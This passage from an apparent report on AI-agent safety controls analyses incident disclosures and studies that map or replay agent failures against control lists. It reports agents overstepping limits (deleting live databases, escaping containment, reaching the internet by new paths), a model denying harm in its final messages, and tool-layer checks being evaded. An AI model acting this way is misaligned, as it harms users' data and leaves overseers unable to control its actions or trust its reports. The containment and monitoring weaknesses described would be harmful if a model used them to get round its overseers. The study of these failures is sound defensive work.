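Even where a list applies, a test of hacking ability has to violate part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched off safeguards that their customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task can fall to less than 1% of its usual level under the instructions and software that customers get. A company that follows the item on testing before release therefore creates a more dangerous agent than the one it plans to sell, and has to rely mostly on containment. A list for testers needs to require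 isolation, while a list for deployers can recommend it only "where possible" because deployers normally have several layers of protection running at once.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Anthropic wrote the prompts and supplied the models, Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The joint guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. A contractor that builds tests for a developer doesn't clearly belong to any of the groups in either document. A control list item on isolation would need to name one party to check the connection before each run, so that the other could ask for the result.

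### Measures that can fail a test

OpenAI first responded in August by strengthening its sandboxes and extending its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't.

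This was not enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed. Within three months, OpenAI had found that both a barrier and a stop mechanism did not work when needed.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described more specific measures, which were moving training into an offline environment and having the company's strongest models attack its boundaries. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models test the containment continually. If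 monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

An outsider can test these measures, but nobody can test "isolate the agent" in the same way, because the phrase doesn't specify what the agent must be isolated from, which exceptions are acceptable, or how anyone would notice a failure. OpenAI's old sandbox could have satisfied it while connected to an online service. To test "no live internet access", a tester runs a program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside server. Any reply means the control has failed. To test the halt, a tester starts a job, orders it to stop and times the last output. If that output arrives after 36 seconds, the control has failed. The tester can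 repeat this on many jobs, including busy ones, and report the slowest time.

Continual attacks on the containment are harder to score, because finding no hole doesn't prove that there is none. The result depends on how capable the attacking model is and how long it tries. An item could still require an organisation to record both, along with the date and whatever the attacker found. The record would go out of date with each new model, which is a good reason to repeat the test. OpenAI likewise writes in its technical report that setting security guarantees once is not enough.

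The 35-second halt time starts at the order to stop, not at the agent's first harmful action. On 27 June nobody gave an order, so a faster halt would have made no difference. A 35-second halt would also have been too late to save PocketOS's database. Under the August targets, an agent could act for about an hour after the monitors first detected it, even if everyone met their deadlines. The automatic stop removes that delay when a model reaches the internet, but stopping an agent that damages internal systems may still require a person.

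Anthropic's new rules for its testing partners can be tested in a similar way. Before every evaluation, partners should verify that the only outside connection is to the model. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Confirming that a solution exists addresses a problem both companies had, because agents given an impossible task tended to look for a way around it. The ten common items include no such check.

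### How much the laboratories disclosed

These accounts are far more detailed than the case reports from ordinary companies. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long, and the METR and Redwood analysis is 91 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's reasoning. Nothing comparable exists for the incident with Yue's inbox or the PocketOS deletion.

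The laboratories also have records of the runs where nothing went wrong, which no incident database can offer. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents it found. This figure doesn't measure how often isolation worked, because it doesn't show how many of the environments were actually open. Anthropic could work out that number, which would provide the missing denominator for this control.

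Hugging Face's account can be used to check OpenAI's. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the company's postmortem, reported that most of the agent's actions failed and that it made every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud systems as a simulation that changed nothing. The two companies confirmed they were investigating the same event when they found the same stolen credentials in their separate records. Few victims of the deployed agents had a second set of logs to compare with their own.

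The gaps in these reports are mostly about what people knew and why they acted as they did. OpenAI reports that on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, but doesn't explain what they knew or why they thought it safe. This is the most important missing fact for judging the monitoring, because it would show whether the fault lay in the alert, the escalation rules or the staff's judgement. A small company can be more open about such decisions, as Grigorev was about overruling his agent's advice.

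Outside investigators could not fill the gap because their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the warning in late May and the detection on 19 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data.

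In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, including examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its automated reviews generally took place after evaluations had run and covered only a sample of the transcripts. An assessor who relies on a laboratory's published account should therefore treat a claim that monitoring would have prevented a failure as the company's estimate until someone with access to the unpublished logs has checked it.

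## Studies that map many incidents onto controls

Some researchers review many past incidents and judge which controls would have stopped each one. This method, called retrospective mapping, has given very different impressions of how well controls for agents work. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance concluded that its own framework could have prevented or substantially reduced all ten incidents it examined. In November, a review of published research found strong test evidence for only 32 of 660 links between a safeguard and an attack. The two studies differ most in what they accept as evidence that a control works.

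### From an incident to a verdict

To map incidents onto controls, researchers choose the incidents, classify what failed in each one, match each failure to controls, and decide whether those controls would have changed the outcome. In the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent found an overly powerful token and used it to delete a live database and its backups. This incident shows how much each step affects the mapping's result.

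A study of attacks would exclude the PocketOS incident because nobody attacked the company, while a study of coding agents would include it. If a control list is mostly about attackers, its score can depend largely on which kinds of incidents a study includes.

Coding then reduces a long account to a label. "Excessive access", "no confirmation before a deletion" and "backups stored with the data" all describe PocketOS accurately, but they match different items. Almost any list has an item on excessive access, while the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has none that would have helped with the backup problem.

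Matching an incident to a control does not show that the control would have prevented it. For example, a control requiring minimum access might have changed nothing at PocketOS, which did not know what its token could do.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known, affects these studies. Coders usually work from postmortems, whose writers have already picked out the few details that led to the harm. Crane's account of PocketOS focuses on one token in one unrelated file. Before the deletion, that file was presumably one of many, and nobody had a reason to look at it.

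### The Cloud Security Alliance's ten incidents

In its March papers, the Alliance applies its January framework to ten incidents from the seven weeks after the framework was published. It concludes that the controls, if fully implemented, appear sufficient to have prevented or substantially mitigated all ten. The timing strengthens the test because nobody could have written the framework to fit incidents that had not happened yet.

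The rest of the design made a bad result for the framework unlikely. The papers acknowledge that the Alliance was assessing its own framework, selected the incidents as failures of governance, and inferred each control's effect from its intended purpose. A governance framework will almost always have an item relevant to such an incident. And if researchers assume that controls work as intended, they can never reach the verdict "was in place and failed". Under that assumption, Replit's code freeze would have counted as effective because it was meant to stop all changes.

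The conclusion also treats preventing an incident and reducing its harm as the same result, so a framework that prevented all ten incidents would do no better than one that prevented none but made each less harmful. The condition "if fully implemented" leaves out whether organisations would have adopted the controls. It also assumes that they would have chosen the right ones, because the framework assigns controls according to how much autonomy an agent should have.

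A control list can get a perfect score even if most of its items are useless. The ten common items would score five out of five on the incidents at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, OpenClaw and Cline, because least privilege alone would probably have prevented each of them. A list can also get a perfect score by chance when there are few incidents. Even on a random sample of ten incidents, a list that stops 90% of incidents would get a perfect score about a third of the time, and one that stops 75% would do so about once in 18 attempts.

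The gaps that the Alliance found in its framework are more persuasive than the score, since it had little reason to exaggerate them.

### Why 52 of 62 incidents fall under one layer

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, sorted 62 incidents by the kind of control that failed. Their framework has four layers:

- **Single agent:** least privilege, spending caps and limits on repeated attempts.
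- **Groups of agents:** controls on shared memory, and barriers that stop one agent's error from spreading to others.
- **Human oversight:** approval steps, alerts and kill switches.
- **Operations:** testing before release, agent identity, monitoring and the rollback of faulty releases.

Of the 62 incidents, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' postmortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from another repository. The set includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on working products, so it does not measure realised harm.

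Each incident has one primary layer and may have contributing layers. The table also includes results from two other studies in the same paper, which cover 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments.

| Layer | Incidents with this primary layer | Incidents involving this layer at all | Tools with full coverage | Tools with partial coverage | Average deployment score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
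| Single agent | 52 | 53 | 11 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Groups of agents | 7 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Human oversight | 2 | 43 | 8 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Operations | 1 | 49 | 9 | 11 | 0.24 |

The first column of figures largely reflects a coding rule, so it is not enough by itself to show that control lists should concentrate on single agents. When several layers contributed to an incident, Telukunta and colleagues assigned the incident to the earliest layer that would have interrupted it by working correctly, and the single-agent layer comes first. Least privilege belongs to that layer, so any incident that tighter access would have stopped is counted there, however badly the approval step or the monitoring also failed. All five deployed-agent cases would be counted there too.

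Under the opposite rule, which assigns each incident to the last layer involved, 49 of the 62 would instead count as failures of operations. Neither rule is wrong, but readers need to know which one produced the figure. Telukunta and colleagues had expected many more incidents in the layers for groups of agents and human oversight, which have only nine between them. They acknowledge that their rule pushes incidents towards the single-agent layer.

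They give more weight to the finding that 51 of the 62 incidents involved more than one layer. Of the 52 single-agent failures, 36 also involved human oversight and 43 also involved operations. This fits the case reports, where an agent with too much access could usually also act without approval or delete a backup. This overlap is a reason to install several kinds of control, but it does not show that an organisation needs all of them to prevent an incident. The coding rule implies that one working control in the primary layer would have been enough.

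### What the coders agreed on

Language models did the coding in the CASE study. Claude Opus 4.8 read each of 363 candidate accounts twice, with differently worded instructions each time, and extracted the features of the failure. Fixed rules then assigned the failure to a layer based on these features. Later, GPT-5.6, a model from another company, coded the same accounts with one of the two sets of instructions. Telukunta, the lead author, settled the disagreements.

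Raw agreement was high. The two Claude runs agreed on 347 of the 363 accounts (96%), and the two companies' models agreed on 331 (91%). But most of the accounts were not agent incidents at all, so coders who rejected nearly everything would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

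A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported values are 0.83 for the two Claude runs and 0.643 for the two companies' models. These values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about three quarters of the accounts.

The value of 0.83 shows that rewording the instructions makes little difference, but not that the codes are right, because a model that misclassifies a kind of incident will probably do so with either wording. The value of 0.643 is the better guide to how far an independent coder would agree. Most of those disagreements were about whether an account described an agent incident at all, and settling them increased the set from 50 incidents to 62. So the choice of coder changed the number of incidents by about a quarter, but changed the primary layer of only one incident.

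The models agreed much less about the contributing layers. The average overlap between their lists was 0.173, where 1 would mean identical lists. For comparison, two coders who each name two layers and have one in common have an overlap of 0.33. The models could still have agreed that several layers were involved while naming different ones, so the total of 51 may be more reliable than the breakdown into 36 and 43.

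PocketOS shows how such disagreements can arise even between careful coders. The primary layer is easy to code, because a narrower token would have stopped the deletion. But it is unclear how to code the fact that nobody had to approve the command. The coding rule assigns a failure to human oversight if a point of oversight existed and was inadequate, and PocketOS had none. The framework's inventory, however, lists approval steps under human oversight. It also splits rollback between two layers, putting reversal of an agent's actions under oversight and reversal of a faulty release under operations.

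### Whether the controls were available and in use

Mapping an incident to a control that would have prevented it leaves open whether the organisation could have bought that control and whether organisations use it. Telukunta and colleagues looked for evidence on both questions in public documents.

Their review of 22 tools found that products specialise. Four of the six filters and gateways fully covered the single-agent layer, but none fully covered human oversight. Eight of the nine monitoring products fully covered operations, but only one fully covered oversight. All seven products for building and running agents fully covered oversight. A company that buys a filter and a monitoring product may therefore lack a proper approval step.

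The label "full coverage" is generous, because a tool qualifies if its documents explain at least one of the layer's mechanisms in operational detail. A product with a well-documented spending cap could get full marks for the single-agent layer without any way to limit what an agent can access. Telukunta and colleagues also did not run the tools, so their review is based on vendors' descriptions and doesn't show whether the controls would work during an incident.

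The study of 35 deployments has a larger problem. Telukunta and colleagues scored each company from case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements, and marked a control as absent if these sources did not mention it. Kumar and colleagues would have marked it "unknown". Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, and a case study meant to attract customers may describe what the agent does but not how the company restrains it.

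All 35 deployments fell into the lowest of the framework's maturity bands. The scoring formula makes this less dramatic than it sounds:

M = 0.6 × (lowest layer score) + 0.4 × (average layer score)

None of the companies had published evidence of controls on groups of agents, so every company's lowest layer score was zero. With that zero, a company needed to average at least 0.83 on its other three layers to leave the lowest band, which ends at 0.25. The typical company scored 0.25 on each of those three, for an overall score of 0.075. Evidence of just two controls on groups of agents would have moved it into the next band.

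Telukunta and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 8.6% of comparable deployments have such controls. That estimate requires a random sample of deployments and a reliable way of detecting the controls, and they had neither. Their scoring rule also favours their own hypothesis, since they had predicted that most deployments would score low. The study is better evidence of which controls companies disclose than of which they use. It can't show whether a particular company had a control in place when its agent failed.

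### Counting only links that a source reports

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method to map safeguards onto attacks on agents. It linked a safeguard to an attack only where a source explicitly connected the two, or where an experiment had tested the safeguard against the attack. The search covered research papers, security advisories and incident reports published up to July 2026. The study kept 98 of 186 candidates and extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 distinct safeguards from them.

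This left 660 links out of more than 128,000 possible pairs. An empty pair means only that none of the 98 sources connected the safeguard to the attack, so the safeguard may still be relevant. A mapping based on broad categories would have linked many of these pairs by assuming, for example, that any filter for hidden instructions is relevant to every prompt injection.

| Evidence for the link | Links | Share of all 660 |
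|---|---|---|
| Tested, strong protection | 32 | 5% |
| Tested, partial protection | 107 | 16% |
| Tested, limited protection | 139 | 21% |
| Not tested against that attack | 382 | 58% |

"Strong" means that the safeguard dealt with the core of the attack in the test and left it little chance of succeeding. One of the weaker results concerns AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious text in the documents an agent searches, where it stays until a matching question retrieves it. Its developers tried a filter for unusual-looking text and a step that rephrases the question before the search. Truong-Le and colleagues rated both as limited. An "input filtering" item on a control list would match this attack even though the filter did little to stop it.

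These figures don't measure how often controls succeed in actual use. Researchers who publish a new attack have an incentive to show that it defeats existing defences, which probably lowers the share of strong results. Truong-Le and colleagues also excluded ordinary model errors, so the review covers almost no failures without an attacker. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 try to prevent an attack and only two are for recovery afterwards, so an assessor who relied on this literature would learn very little about recovery measures such as backups.

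The two coders often disagreed about what to count as an attack. One found 280 and the other 251, but only 164 attacks were found by both. They put these shared attacks in the same class 79% of the time, a kappa of 0.75, but agreed only 41% of the time on which part of the system a safeguard protects. The agreement figures for the main coding fields do not include the ratings of strong, partial and limited, which matter most for judging prevention. The authors resolved the differences by going back to the sources, which makes the final data consistent, but another team could get noticeably different totals from the same 98 sources.

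### How Cyber Essentials came to be 99% effective

People in ordinary cybersecurity have been mapping controls onto failures for longer. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme from 2014, began as a retrospective mapping. According to the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, its predecessor investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. The five controls are firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt installation of software updates.

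The government then paid Lancaster University to test the scheme. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that were unsuitable. They interviewed four small firms, modelled each firm's network on paper, and judged whether the five controls would have protected it. A later journal version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports the results for the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of the firms.

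| Vulnerabilities | Mitigated | Partly mitigated | Not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 131 (65.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 8 (4%) |
| The 137 that applied to at least one firm | 95 (69%) | 40 (29%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The summary of the 2015 report gives a much better-known number, that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities in the firms. This number includes partial mitigation and probably counts a vulnerability once for every firm it affects, since 135 of 137 is only 98.5%. A later UK government evaluation of the scheme repeats the 99% figure but describes the vulnerabilities simply as "mitigated". The study supports figures ranging from 65.5% to 99%, depending on what one counts.

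The difference matters because, in 38 of the 40 cases, "partly mitigated" means that the firm would be exposed until the software's maker had released a fix and the firm had installed it. An assessor looking at a real break-in would have to ask whether the fix existed on that day. If it did not, the assessor would conclude that the update control could not have prevented the attack.

In some ways, the Lancaster test is still better than any comparable test for agents. The researchers drew vulnerabilities at random from a list of more than 10,000, so they did not pick cases that suited the scheme. They checked which vulnerabilities applied to each firm before judging the controls, and two researchers made the judgements independently. They also included a category for cases where the controls failed, and they assigned some cases to it.

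Such and colleagues assumed near-perfect use of the controls and considered only remote attacks with widely available tools. Software updates helped with 87.5% of the vulnerabilities, but they were the least-used measure among the firms in their survey, and only a little over half of the firms installed them systematically. Some verdicts were also inconsistent. Such and colleagues write in one passage that updating is only a partial remedy for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, because small firms often depend on someone else's servers. In another passage they write that updates, firewalls and access control could together protect every firm fully.

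Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* reports insurers' research in which organisations with the controls were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Unlike a mapping, this research includes organisations that had no incident, although those with the controls may also be better run in other ways. Nobody has published a similar figure for agents, though insurers that cover them could eventually collect one.

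### Covering 86% of techniques

The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, publishes a list of 153 safeguards and a mapping to show how well they work. Its *CIS Community Defense Model v1.0 for CIS Controls v7.1* (2020) explains that the center's analysts first used reports on real incidents to choose five important types of attack, such as ransomware and misuse by insiders. They used a public catalogue called ATT&CK to break each type into the techniques an attacker needs, and then checked which safeguards work against each technique.

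For the second version, the Center for Internet Security (2021) reported that the full list defends against about 86% of the techniques in the catalogue. The smallest and cheapest group of safeguards covers 77% to 86% of the techniques for each of the five types of attack.

The 86% is a share of techniques, not attacks. Covering that share could stop nearly every attack or very few, depending on how the techniques combine and whether the attacker has alternatives. Suppose an attack needs five techniques, and each has an independent 86% chance of being on the covered list. The chance that at least one is covered is more than 99.9%, and blocking one might be enough to end the attack. The chance that all five are covered is only 47%. An attacker who knows the list can also look for an attack that uses only the other 14%.

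Coverage here includes techniques that a safeguard could detect as well as those it could mitigate, according to *CIS Community Defense Model v2.0…Coming to a Computer Near You*. The difference matters when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, because detecting the deletion doesn't prevent it. The Center for Internet Security has the same conflict of interest as the Cloud Security Alliance, since the experts who help write its safeguards also apply the model, according to the Center's *CIS Community Defense Model 2.0* (2021).

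The Center's work is still useful for deciding which safeguards to install first. The Center found that maintaining a secure configuration was the most useful single safeguard against all five types of attack. Mapping agent incidents onto controls could produce a similar ranking, which might be useful even if the percentages were not.

### Designing a mapping that a list can fail

A fair test would use incidents that happened after the list was finished. The Hugging Face attack is therefore a fair test of the joint guidance, but not of the October practices. The Alliance's selection shows that the right dates alone don't make a test fair. Researchers should also decide in advance which incidents to include, such as every failure without an attacker that a named database adds in the next six months, and keep the awkward ones.

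The coders should not know who wrote the list or, as far as possible, how each incident ended. An agent's complete log, cut off shortly before the harm, would be a better source than a postmortem with its last paragraph deleted, because the postmortem's writer chose the earlier details with the ending in mind. These logs should be mixed with logs from runs in which nothing went wrong. AI laboratories have both kinds. Coders would choose the controls they thought each run needed. If they chose the same controls for the harmless runs, that would show their choices had little to do with the failure. The coders should include people, or models from different companies, and the study should report how often they agreed on whether a control would have prevented the incident.

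Researchers also need to make it possible for an item to fail, by using all six verdicts, including "was in place and failed" and "cannot be judged", and by reporting "would have prevented it" separately from "would have reduced the harm". They could add a few decoys to the list, items that sound sensible but could not have affected the incidents, such as publishing an annual statement on responsible AI. If coders credit the decoys with preventing two incidents in ten, the same score for a real item is not evidence that the item works. Publishing predictions in advance would also help. Telukunta and colleagues compared their results with their earlier hypotheses and reported that two had failed, which makes the rest of their paper easier to trust.

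## Experiments that rerun incidents with controls switched on

Researchers can also test a control by rebuilding an incident, switching the control on and letting an AI model make the decision again. Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, published the largest experiment of this kind in November 2026. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, recorded very little harm under most of the controls they tried. They did not report how often the same rebuilt incidents caused harm with the controls off, which weakens the evidence that the controls prevented harm. Their approval control also relied on a simulated user who approved only what the task called for, whereas real users approve much more.

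### The Replit report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a causal claim with five parts. Their version of the Replit deletion has these:

| Part | Replit replication |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a broken search for executives in a demonstration app |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | Tests that use the live database |
| Action | Running the tests |
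| Harm | The loss of 1,206 live records |

The preview, test and live versions of the app share one database, as documented in a file in the repository. The tests start by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the real table, even though the task doesn't mention deleting data.

In the comparison condition, the task is the same, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. If agents cause harm in k₁ of n₁ sessions with the hazard and in k₀ of n₀ sessions without it, the estimate of the hazard's effect is:

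τ̂ = k₁/n₁ − k₀/n₀

Across all the replications, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), an estimated effect of about 18 percentage points.

In the Replit replication, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the shared database, and in none of the 15 where the tests had their own temporary database. Using a temporary database is a way of separating environments, so the comparison tests a control as well as a cause. It supports the verdict that separation would have prevented the deletion, but only if the replication reproduced the mechanism of the original incident, and the Replit agent attributed the loss to a different command.

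The models behind this average differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 6 sessions of the main experiment or in 60 repeats, so separation could not have made it safer here, though it was decisive for other models.

### Checks on the rebuilt incidents

AI agents built the replications, so Wang and colleagues needed ways to catch bad ones. Before testing any model, they run a script that acts recklessly. The script must cause the harm when the hazard is present and never in the comparison condition. Code also checks that the files, tools and prompts of the two conditions differ only in the hazard. If a replication meets these requirements, the difference in harm rates between the conditions is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication.

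The replication also has to resemble the reported incident, because even a sound experiment could otherwise test an event that never happened. A model from another company works through the task to confirm that ordinary work leads to the hazard. Every detail must come from the report or its main sources, with neutral defaults for the gaps, and the builder may not add rules, hints or pressure.

Code checks what each session left behind, such as files, payments and sent mail, to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would have been unreliable, since Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

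Some replications still had faults. Seven had no comparison condition that differed only in the hazard. Four others included a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the original reports, although removing it made almost no difference to the harm.

The choice of builder matters more. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was similar (11 of 30 sessions, against 11 of 33). But for only 6 of the 11 incidents did both versions give the same result on whether the hazard led to the harm. Averages over many replications are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

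### What the models repeated

Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident reports. Two conflicted with their own sources and seven could not be confirmed. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained, in 38 combinations of setting and cause. The researchers favoured the best-documented incidents in each combination and produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models ran each condition at least three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

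The table shows the share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present, with the number of replications in brackets. An incident with two causes counts under both. In the comparison conditions, each model's overall rate of harm was at most 1%.

| Replications | GPT luna | GPT sol | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker (48) | 20% | 24% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
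| Prompt injection and similar (43) | 7% | 9% | 0% | 22% | 28% |
| Malicious or altered components (13) | 49% | 73% | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| All (108) | 18% | 25% | 19% | 31% | 33% |

These rates measure how dangerous a hazard is once an agent encounters it, not how often agents encounter it. Malicious or altered components caused the most harm in the replications. But of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 incidents), and taking a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that people would normally require (21).

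Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%). The five models in the main experiment reproduced it in only 57 (53%). Another 23 replications needed an older or weaker model, and 16 needed changes, such as giving the agent more time or adding a product detail missing from the report.

The remaining 12 never reproduced. Seven are deletions or cloud failures whose reports describe the harmful command but little of the session before it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. An experimenter can't measure how well a control prevents harm that never occurs in the rerun, though failing to reproduce an incident doesn't show that its report is false.

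The rates will also go out of date. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, while the five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of sessions on those same replications.

### Harm with the controls on

Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the replications with controls. The controls were of four kinds and came from the incident reports or the vendors' later fixes. For 25 of the 62, the researchers then varied the situation to try to get past the control.

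The group of instructions and labels includes rules in the agent's prompt and markings that separate outside text from the user's request. Of the ten common items, the markings correspond to distrust of outside content, but prompt rules correspond to none. Wang and colleagues also include in this group a model that reviews actions, though it is closer to monitoring.

Tool-layer checks are limits that software enforces, such as lists of permitted actions, restricted credentials and spending caps. Most of these are forms of least privilege. Confirmation by a simulated user corresponds to approval before high-impact actions. Data-flow tracking records where data came from and uses that to decide what an action may do with it. None of the ten items matches it directly, but the closest is distrust of outside content.

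The table gives sessions with harm out of all finished sessions.

| Control | GPT luna | GPT sol | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | 0 of 39 | 3 of 42 | 2 of 39 | 11 of 39 | 10 of 39 |
| Instructions or labels, situation varied | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tool-layer checks | 3 of 144 | 6 of 154 | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 144 |
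| Tool-layer checks, situation varied | 7 of 69 | 17 of 76 | 22 of 69 | 22 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
| Simulated user confirms | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Data-flow tracking, situation varied | 0 of 12 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

How well instructions and labels worked depended heavily on the model. With these controls on, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still caused harm in more than a quarter of their sessions, while the other three models did so in at most 7%.

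With tool-layer checks, the harm rate across the five models was 4%, but it rose to 28% when the situation was varied, ranging from 10% for GPT-5.6-luna to 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Data-flow tracking did better in the varied situations, with a harm rate of 5% across all five models. Nobody tried to get past the confirmation step, so its perfect record comes from an easier test.

The experiment did not test several common items, including agent identity, logging and backup. It could not have shown any benefit from backup, because it counted a deletion as harm even if someone could restore the data.

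### No baseline for the same incidents

The effect of a control is the difference between two harm rates on the same incidents, with the hazard H present in both:

effect = Pr[h | do(H), control off] − Pr[h | do(H), control on]

Wang and colleagues report the harm rate with each kind of control on, but they report the rate with controls off only for all 108 replications together, not for the ones on which they tested each kind. If the replications with tool-layer checks were typical, those checks cut GPT-5.6-luna's harm from 18% to 2%. But in 51 of the 108, none of the five models caused harm even without a control, so a control tested only on those would show no harm even if it had no effect.

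This concern applies especially to data-flow tracking, which suits attacks that use injected text to send data out. Without any control, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions replicating 12 such exploits on real products. If the tests of data-flow tracking drew mainly on replications like these, the models' own resistance would explain most of the zeros. Wang and colleagues have released their session logs, so someone could calculate the missing rates.

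The indirect evidence for tool-layer checks is better. When the variations got past these checks, harm rose again, to 28%, within the 18% to 33% range for replications without controls. If the checks had no effect, getting past them should not have increased harm. However, the variations covered fewer incidents and could have made agents more likely to attempt the harmful action.

One control did have a direct comparison, in an incident where a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which software checked at every call. This is good evidence for the item on vetted components, but only for a version that checks again after the first approval.

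The samples are also small. A result of 0 in 27 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 12%, by the formula Wang and colleagues use. Those 27 sessions cover only about nine situations, with three sessions per condition. Extra runs of the same situation add little information, because differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explain 2%.

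### The cost in unfinished tasks

A control that stops an agent from doing anything will also prevent harm, so the experiment recorded how often agents finished the user's task. GPT-5.6-luna finished the task in 94 of 234 sessions without a control (40%), but in only 7 of 27 with the confirmation control (26%). The agent may have been waiting for an answer, or the simulated user may have refused a step the task needed.

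The other four models finished their tasks more often with confirmation than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, finished in 81% of sessions with confirmation and 57% of those without a control. An approval step is unlikely to make an agent better at its work, so the confirmed tasks were probably easier. If so, the figures for GPT-5.6-luna may understate how much confirmation reduces task completion.

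Better-designed approval may interfere very little with agents' work. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents finished all 97 harmless tasks from a standard benchmark with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. The approvers in this study were also simulated.

### Hazard warnings and restated rules

Wang and colleagues changed one element of a replication at a time to find out why agents caused harm. They used the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most, so this experiment does have a baseline for the same incidents. The table gives the range of harm rates across the five models.

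| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of equal length after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states only the fact behind the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| User's message restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Safe way to finish the task is available | 67% to 100% |
| Task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

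Restating a rule failed to prevent most of the harm, much as it failed for Replit's customer, who had repeated his order eleven times. When the researchers reran individual harmful steps, however, repeating the rule at least halved the harm in 13 of the 34 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in none of the 49 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

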